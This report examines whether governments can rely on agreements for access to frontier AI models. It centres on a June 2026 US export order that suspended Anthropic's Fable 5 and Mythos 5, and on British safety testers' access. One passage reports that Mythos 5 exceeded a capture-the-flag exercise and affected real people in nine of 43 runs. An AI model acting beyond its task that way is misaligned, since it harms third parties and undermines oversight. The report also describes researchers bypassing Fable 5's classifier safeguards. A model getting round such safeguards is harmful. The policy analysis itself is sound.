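# Whether governments can trust agreements on access to frontier AI models

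## What an access agreement promises and why the promise is hard to believe

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Very few countries have companies that make them, chiefly the United States, and customers everywhere else depend on those companies being willing and free to serve them. An access agreement is any contract, memorandum or treaty that promises such customers continued use. The supplier state is the one whose law governs the company, and the recipient state is the one whose government, firms or citizens rely on the model.

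Governments have only begun to discuss such agreements among themselves. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, which their countries could use to build cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Granados Hernández, in *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, objected that access would then be a privilege that Washington could grant or remove at will. A signed agreement does not by itself remove this problem, because the state that signs it can later order the company to stop providing access.

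### Who can interrupt the service

A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing capacity can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The leading American companies mostly sell hosted access instead, in which the provider keeps the file on computers it controls and the customer sends requests over a network. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts a hosted model with a fighter aircraft, which is largely fixed once the buyer has it. A provider can monitor, reconfigure, limit or revoke a hosted model long after the customer has come to rely on it.

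The provider is therefore the first party able to interrupt access, and it can do so without a political reason. In *Import Imperatives* (2026), an essay on how countries without frontier developers should buy AI, Anton Leicht points out that the young companies setting the standard terms are still experimenting with their prices and products, and that customers usually cannot enforce the conditions of access.

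If the provider rents its computers from a cloud company, that company can also stop the service. Microsoft, one of the largest such companies, has tried to reassure European customers by pledging to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its service, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But customers could still lose access before a court ruled.

The supplier government has power over both. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department gave the developer Anthropic 90 minutes to shut foreigners out of its newest model (*License to model*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer). A government can also decide who gets access in the first place. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Washington choosing which allies could use the models most capable in cyber operations. Two weeks later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access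 to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models.

This makes "access" hard to promise precisely. The Chicago Policy Review article predicts that Washington will offer different partners different versions of the same system, some delayed, some limited, and some more closely monitored. It says an ally would need to know what determines the level of capability it receives, when the supplier may restrict access, and what protection it has against abrupt withdrawal. If an agreement didn't specify how the level of capability is set, the supplier could provide a much weaker model than the ally's competitors use without breaking any term.

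### Dearer, slower or gone

Leicht sorts the importer's risks into three grades of severity, which is useful because the remedies differ greatly in cost. The mildest risk is that the exporter exploits its customers as a difficult software vendor might, by raising prices or leaving the full-strength model out of next year's contract. The remedy is competition between developers. A recipient can write its own scaffolding (the software that connects a model to a particular task) so that one company's model can replace another's, and it can avoid data-centre deals that tie the building to a single developer.

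The second grade is a reduction in supply. Running a model for customers takes a great deal of computing power, which the exporter can always use for something else, such as training its next model or serving domestic customers. Leicht compares this to the oil exporters' cartel, with the difference that an importer cannot stockpile AI capability. An exporter can also claim a shortage that no outsider can verify, which takes the dispute outside the contract. The remedies are computing power from several sources in several countries or, at a higher cost, enough domestic capacity to run the models.

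The third risk is a cut-off, in which the supplier state ends or suspends access or orders others to. Swapping one American model for another doesn't help if the order covers both. Leicht thinks no importer can avoid this risk entirely, because an economy that ran on wartime infrastructure in peacetime would go broke. He recommends secure domestic installations for national-security uses, with contracts to match, and as a fallback, a second-rank developer in a dependable allied country, such as France's Mistral.

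Leicht's February 2026 essay treats a full cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. By May, he was warning on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that access would soon be "scarce and selective". The American order came a month later and lasted 18 days. That was too short to test his prediction of lasting ruin, but the prospect of such damage did not stop the United States from issuing the order. The Chicago Policy Review article, published after access returned, still advises Europe to negotiate within the American ecosystem for the near term while rebuilding its own capacity wherever losing access would be intolerable.

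Leicht's point about storage applies to hosted access, which depends on a continuing supply of computing. A government can, however, keep a copy of the weights, which will still work after relations sour if it has the machines to run them. But the copy becomes outdated, and the supplier can refuse to provide its successor.

### Why an honest promise can fail

Suppose a supplier government promises never to interrupt access. It may well mean it, since the promise wins customers for its companies and pleases its allies. Two years later, its security agency learns that foreign users can get around the model's safeguards and use it to attack computer networks. Stopping all foreign use immediately now looks better to the government than keeping the promise. The recipient could foresee this kind of situation when the agreement was signed, so it had reason to discount the promise even if it was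 sincere.

This is the commitment problem, and scholars of war worked it out first. *Introduction* (Reiter 2025), the opening chapter of a book on credibility in foreign policy, traces the argument to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s the United States threatened nuclear war to protect its allies, but an enemy could reasonably doubt the threat because carrying it out would have been suicidal. Schelling's answer was a commitment device, an arrangement that changes the choice a government will later face by making it impossible or far too damaging to back out.

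James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a commitment believable. A leader can tie hands, which means arranging to be worse off later if they fail to follow through. In Fearon's model, this happens because a domestic audience punishes leaders who back down. A leader can also sink costs by spending money beforehand, for example to mobilise troops. In the model's equilibria, leaders do not bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon notes that the logic that rules out bluffing does not seem to operate in every real case.

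This difference matters for access to AI. When a supplier state subsidises a data centre abroad, it sinks a cost, and the recipient learns something about how much today's government values the relationship. But the money is gone whatever the next government does, so unless the recipient can keep the building or the machines, the subsidy gives nobody a reason to hold back from cutting off access in a later crisis. A commitment that ties the supplier's hands would still constrain it then, which is why a government would hesitate to accept one.

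Reiter thinks states normally hesitate to commit themselves. He argues that they avoid tying their hands over war, prefer to show commitment by sinking costs up front, and write escape language into their treaties. By his account, every alliance since 1945 contains such language, and no state has clearly violated one. That record is weak evidence that alliance treaties bind states, because the escape language leaves so little to violate. Reiter limits his claim to commitments to fight and allows that governments weigh credibility against flexibility differently elsewhere. But a model that can find and exploit software flaws is probably close enough to a weapon that a supplier will want similar escape language.

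### Pledged assets

Businesses have long made their promises credible by handing over something valuable that the other side keeps if the promise is broken. Economists call this a hostage, though "pledged asset" is plainer. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that firms rely on such pledges to support exchange, and he explained how they work in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

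In his model a manufacturer can use general or special equipment. Special equipment is cheaper overall but requires an investment, k, that is worthless for any other purpose. If the buyer can cancel for free, the manufacturer must charge enough on completed orders to cover the cancelled ones, and at that higher price the buyer turns down some goods that were worth making. If the buyer instead pledges an asset worth k, which the manufacturer keeps on cancellation, the manufacturer breaks even at a price of v + k, where v is the running cost of production. The buyer then loses k whether it completes the order or cancels, so it cancels only when the goods are worth less to it than v.

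So a party that has made the pledge can still cancel, but it has to take account of what the other party loses. In an access agreement the roles are reversed. The recipient makes the special investment, by training staff and building software around a particular model, and the supplier might cancel. The supplier would therefore make the pledge, and by the same logic the pledge should roughly match the recipient's loss. A much larger pledge would keep a dangerous model in service when the two countries together would be better off without it.

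The holder of a pledge may provoke a breach, or find a technicality, in order to keep the asset. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. An asset the holder doesn't value is safer to pledge for the same reason, but it won't compensate the holder for a breach. A pledge is also useless if the recipient would never dare to seize it. Where a simple bond would invite abuse, Williamson suggests arbitration by knowledgeable outsiders, or having both sides expose specialised assets to each other.

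In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) expects parties that find no credible commitment to make generic investments instead, bring the work in-house, or give up the transaction. The corresponding options for a recipient state are to use whatever model is easiest to replace, build one, or do without.

### An illustrative sum

In an invented example, a supplier state earns 2 billion dollars a year from selling model access to one recipient. At a discount rate of 10%, that income, continuing forever, is worth 2 / 0.10 = 20 billion dollars today. A cut-off would permanently destroy 40% of this trade, so breaking the promise would cost the state 0.40 × 20 = 8 billion dollars.

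Against that stands the temptation, meaning what the supplier believes it would gain by cutting access in a given crisis. If the temptation is 5 billion, the supplier keeps its promise, because 5 is less than 8. At 12 billion it breaks it. A pledged asset of 6 billion raises the cost of breaking the promise to 14 billion, and at a temptation of 12 the supplier holds to its word again. In symbols, the promise holds as long as

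T < sV + H

where T is the temptation, V the present value of the trade, s the share that a cut-off would destroy, and H the pledged asset.

The result depends on how far ahead the supplier looks. A government that counts only the next four years values the same trade at about 6.3 billion, and 40% of that is 2.5 billion, so it would break the promise even at the smaller temptation of 5 billion. With the 6 billion pledge, it would keep the promise at 5 billion but still break it at 12 billion.

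The share s depends on whether the recipient has alternatives. If customers have no substitute, perhaps only a tenth of the trade disappears after a cut-off, and the cost to the supplier falls from 8 billion to 2 billion. The promise is therefore least credible for the recipients that need it most. Leicht's cheap remedy for price rises, software that can switch between models, also helps somewhat against cut-offs if the alternatives lie outside the supplier state's control, because customers can then realistically threaten to leave.

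The recipient cannot observe T. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* complains that the June order showed that Washington can cut off access for reasons it need not disclose beforehand or substantiate afterwards. The recipient therefore cannot tell whether the temptation was 12 billion, or 5 billion that frightened officials mistook for 12 billion.

### Whose 8 billion?

The calculation's weakest assumption is that one actor weighs all the gains and losses. The 2 billion a year goes mostly to companies and their shareholders, and the 8 billion is largely other people's money to the officials who order a cut-off. Those officials seldom bear its commercial cost, but they may well be held responsible for an attack they failed to prevent.

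Washington's conduct in 2026 fits this. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, notes that the administration that issued the order had made exporting American AI a goal. The commercial interest was therefore represented within the government, and it did not prevent the order, though it may have helped to shorten it. Fearon's mechanism is little help here because it depends on leaders fearing a domestic audience, and foreign customers cannot vote in US elections.

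A pledge has more force if it consists of something the security officials themselves want. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that countries refused adequate access should stop sending AI chips to the United States and withdraw diplomatic and military support. Those measures would affect security officials directly. But the threat could lose force over time because, according to the Chicago Policy Review article, the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure the US government faces to build a domestic replacement.

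Promises about weapons, reactor fuel and data have met the same difficulty, and the devices that might help fall into six kinds:

- A legal duty gives the recipient a claim that a court or tribunal can hear.
- A penalty attaches a price to the breach, whether in money or in a pledged asset.
- Mutual dependence leaves the recipient holding something the supplier needs.
- A third-party stock puts a reserve in neutral hands, which is simpler with uranium than with computing time.
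- Outside review obliges officials to justify the danger to someone they do not control.
- Physical possession puts the weights, and the machines to run them, in the recipient's hands, so that the present model keeps running even if the supplier withholds the next one.

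## The June 2026 order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5's include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent hacking attempts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because its users are supposed to look for flaws in software. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 has the same underlying model, Anthropic relied heavily on the classifiers to stop its users from hacking with those abilities.

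A week before the release, President Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before launch. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the scheme was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing regime. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several people who said officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the scheme's first test case.

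### A call on Thursday, a shutdown on Friday

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June after its researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials talked to Anthropic for hours but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave it a 90-minute deadline, citing a threat to national security. Anthropic says they gave no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody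 had objected.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, uses such letters to tell one company, in confidence, that specified exports now need a licence. According to Bloomberg's report of the text, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

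A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered Canadians using Fable in Toronto, Canadians in Boston on work visas, and many of Anthropic's own researchers. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

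Lutnick seems to have intended the order to take the models offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising that this would have to happen, and Lutnick told him it was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also interprets the order as an attempt to take Fable off the market for everyone, using export law because that was the tool the government had. On that reading, allies lost access as a side effect of a decision about a domestic product. That risk is hard to cover in an agreement, because the officials making the decision may not be thinking about the ally at all.

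### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly made the government's case on 13 June. He said the administration had told Anthropic about the bypass, but Amodei had called it no serious risk and refused to fix it, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Sacks said the company had put selling a consumer product ahead of safety and had left the government little choice. He said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable.

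A White House official said in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that officials had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti's source. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the order. A source close to the company told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had revoked Mythos access in a case involving a global telecom company without any threat of export controls.

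One official gave Axios a further reason, which did not depend on how serious the bypass was. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a respectable argument, because a short delay may prevent a lot of harm if a model can find flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But officials could have made the same argument before 9 June, when a delay would not have interrupted anyone's work.

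Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said a demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. When it later tested this claim on all of Amazon's report, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic also objected more broadly that nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that resist every bypass, so if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

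Anthropic has the better evidence about what the reported technique could do. It named the models it had compared, so others could check, while the officials who spoke of proof did not publish any. The company's comparison is weaker evidence on whether this technique, or another like it, could unlock Mythos's abilities, because a safeguard that fails somewhere harmless might later fail somewhere dangerous. Fox Business reported that the testers did unlock those abilities, which Anthropic denies. The government's own testers have been cited on both sides. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first round of repairs as inadequate.

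Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the June order. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication. Foreign customers cannot tell how much the dispute influenced the order. This matters to them because Anthropic can retrain a classifier much more easily than it can repair its standing at the Pentagon.

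### Two legal grounds and a missing export

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules on exports, lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

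Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported abilities give the worry about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But it says Lutnick's use of a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners is unprecedented. The order's other ground has a procedural problem. Section 4817 prescribes an interagency and public notice process for identifying a technology as emerging, and four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June whether he had followed it. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what criteria would end the restriction and whether other models had the same capability.

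A more basic problem is that both grounds require an export. With hosted access, only questions and answers cross the border. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The House seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring foreign remote access under export control, which would have been pointless if BIS already had that power.

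A different rule covers foreigners inside the United States, but it leads to the same difficulty. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chat with a model as such a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology itself, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

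One of the Commerce Department's two possible replies rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so the department could argue that access gradually gives the technology away. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with effort, work back from the program to its source code.

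The other reply, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that a dangerous answer from Fable might itself be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for attacking computers. He finds the government's legal framework plausible on its face but is much more doubtful that remote use alone is an export. Even on his theory, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about that from the first phone call.

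A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. However a court might rule, Lutnick had acted against a published position more than a decade old without first withdrawing it.

### What the allies asked for at Evian

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the shutdown lobbying the White House for a British exemption. A source told the British press there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reported in *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The matter then came up at the G7 summit in Evian, France, which opened on 15 June. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would contradict the restriction's purpose and be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

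The official had a point, at least about exempting whole countries. A bypass works the same way in Leeds as in Shenzhen, and Anthropic could not verify which users were British. City AM reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that officials also indicated any relaxation was more likely to apply worldwide than to Britain alone. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, told Fortune (2026) that the six other member governments were "quite annoyed and upset".

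An exemption for a few "trusted partners" was more practical, and delegates raised it with Lutnick at the opening dinner. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that these could be countries or companies. The difference matters because a country on the list could presumably pass access on to its hospitals and banks, while a scheme for companies would let Washington pick which foreign firms got the best tools. French President Emmanuel Macron took up the idea on 17 June in talks with the other leaders and with technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

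The summit produced no scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Macron still expected progress on wider access within weeks, according to the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group.

### How access came back, and for whom

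On 26 June, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" again in a second letter, this time for Americans. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A French engineer working for an American company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French government could not. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for everyone. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

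On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Lutnick set conditions. The company had to hunt for security weaknesses and fix them, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

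Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. When a new model materially advances the frontier in areas that matter to national security, Anthropic will give designated officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will work alongside them during testing. The company will quickly notify the government of significant bypasses and share its threat intelligence before publishing it. It will also provide staff and substantial computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

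Anthropic owes all of these obligations to the US government. Neither Lutnick's conditions nor Anthropic's list entitles customers to notice before another order, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

The episode also led Anthropic to begin drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. The scale may still be useful to importers, because governments have no agreed threshold for acting. An access agreement could use it to specify how serious a bypass must be before the supplier may suspend service. So far only companies are involved in the draft, and no government has promised to respect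 it.

The government's reasons for reversing the order are less clear. Officials described a technical process in which agency heads approved the repairs one after another. Rozenshtein had predicted early on that the government would want a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. According to The Next Web, several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competitors, but no official has confirmed this.

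The allies regained access to Fable when everyone else did, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos for international Glasswing partners. It had earlier spoken of adding 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. At the start of July the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber instead. The EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, the week before. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help design such controls rather than simply have them imposed.

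### A request to OpenAI, and the partner lists

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was a request, unlike the order Anthropic had received. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and to officials' wish to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Altman told employees that the company did not prefer this arrangement for the long term and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

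A foreign customer waiting for GPT-5.6 was in much the same position as one who had lost Fable, except that Anthropic's customers could ask a court to set aside the directive. When a company instead agrees to a request, its customers have no directive to challenge.

In July the arrangement expanded to cover which partners get the strongest cyber models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen the partners for their own programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that new partners would now need explicit government approval. Constantin relates that one of the two sources expected the White House to exercise this control through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said that companies took part voluntarily.

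That may be accurate as a description of the law, since the June executive order compels nobody. But that same month, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure (S&P Global, 2026). A developer can still decline to submit its partner list, but it has an incentive to comply because it knows what happened to Anthropic after that company declined to withdraw Fable.

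### The promises in force on 12 June

Anthropic's customers had agreements with the company, which could promise only what the law allowed it to deliver. When the law changed on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic complied and apologised.

The government's own assurances were looser. Ten days before the letter, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme that avoided licensing, but Lutnick then imposed a licence requirement. The American AI exports programme, which Trump created in July 2025 to supply allies with complete AI systems, offered selected exporters faster review of their licence applications, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). That offer still left the government free to require licences, and it was made to the exporters, so a foreign buyer could not invoke it. The BIS opinions on cloud software were more specific and had stood for longer,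 but they did not stop Lutnick either.

Reports from Evian describe allied leaders asking for exemptions, but none describes a leader invoking an agreement. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether Washington would break a binding promise of access to an ally. It does suggest that an ally would have little time to object, since less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter. The only visible delay came from officials trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

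The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off and that this one had no interagency review. If Britain had held a written promise of access, State Department officials would have been the most likely to remember it, but nobody had to consult them. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped the company test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but British users still lost the model that Friday night along with everyone else.

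## Britain's early access to models for safety testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June order, wants much less access than British businesses do. It asks only for its own specialists to have time with new models before launch. If Washington were to leave any foreign access unrestricted, this would be a likely candidate, because the testers work for a close ally and developers can use their findings. Nevertheless, in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute.

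### What the testers do with a model

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023. It is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Leading developers let it test their models before release, but only voluntarily, as Stan noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the institute's testers gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. They ran it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable 5, so the result reflected the model's own capabilities. They also left internet access on, which was then their standard practice but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the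 exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August.

An ordinary customer couldn't run this test, because the public version includes safeguards. The institute could presumably subscribe to Fable after launch, but it would then be testing the version with safeguards, and its results would come too late to change anything before the public release.

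Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities about equal to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If the British government could test only open models, it would therefore learn what the strongest systems can do to its networks some months after other people had started using them.

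### The memoranda behind the access

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) in February 2025. Most of it concerns public services and economic growth. On testing, the two sides agreed to continue researching the capabilities and security risks of AI systems together. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is worded more loosely, and under it cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Neither company promised in its memorandum to provide a model before release.

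Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, signed its own memorandum with the government in December 2025. DSIT (2025) described it as voluntary and not legally binding, and MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025) gives its term as 36 months. Isaac and Larter's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025) announced a separate research memorandum between the company and the AI Security Institute.

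The British and American governments also have memoranda with each other. In April 2024 they agreed that their testing institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, according to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). They intended to carry out at least one joint test, but on a publicly accessible model. In September 2025 they renewed the partnership as part of the Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. The deal's text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, commits the institutes to work towards common standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models and staff exchanges.

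| Memorandum | Legal force | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Voluntary, not legally binding | No clause on termination |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Voluntary, not legally binding | No clause on termination |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Voluntary, not legally binding | 36-month term |
| UK and US on AI safety, April 2024 | Not stated in the official summary | Not stated in the official summary |
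| UK and US Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Creates no legally binding obligations | Written notice by either side, taking effect after 180 days if they agree no other date |

The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so separate contracts may exist, for example on confidentiality, and they could contain firmer terms. But the published memoranda give Britain's AI testers nothing comparable to the formal agreement between governments under which Britain buys the missiles for its nuclear deterrent.

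The 180-day notice period, the only procedural protection in the table, applies to ending the partnership between the two governments, not to withdrawing access to models. The White House could, without notice, ask a company to withhold a model, because neither government had promised the other any company's models. The deal was also to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a broader trade agreement, so even the non-binding cooperation depended on trade talks.

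The US government has testing memoranda with the same companies. It first signed them with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and had renegotiated them by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A developer can therefore have similar-looking agreements with two governments. If the governments want different things, the developer has good reason to side with the one that can require it to get a licence.

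### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute?

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. By 9 September the press had reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute, which Jones called a first for the company. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that similar US organisations did get access. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute was still collaborating closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

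At that point it looked like the company's own decision. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, Stan wrote. None of these accounts quotes a written request.

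Three unnamed sources, including an official from each government, make it fairly safe to believe that the White House made the request. Its date and its effect on Anthropic are much less certain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, officials must have spoken to the company by about 1 September, more than three weeks before anyone reported it. They may have, since Anthropic was already coordinating access with them. But the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release in early September, and OpenAI rates that model's cyber capability as "critical". Either the request to OpenAI came later, or American agencies had already finished with Astra.

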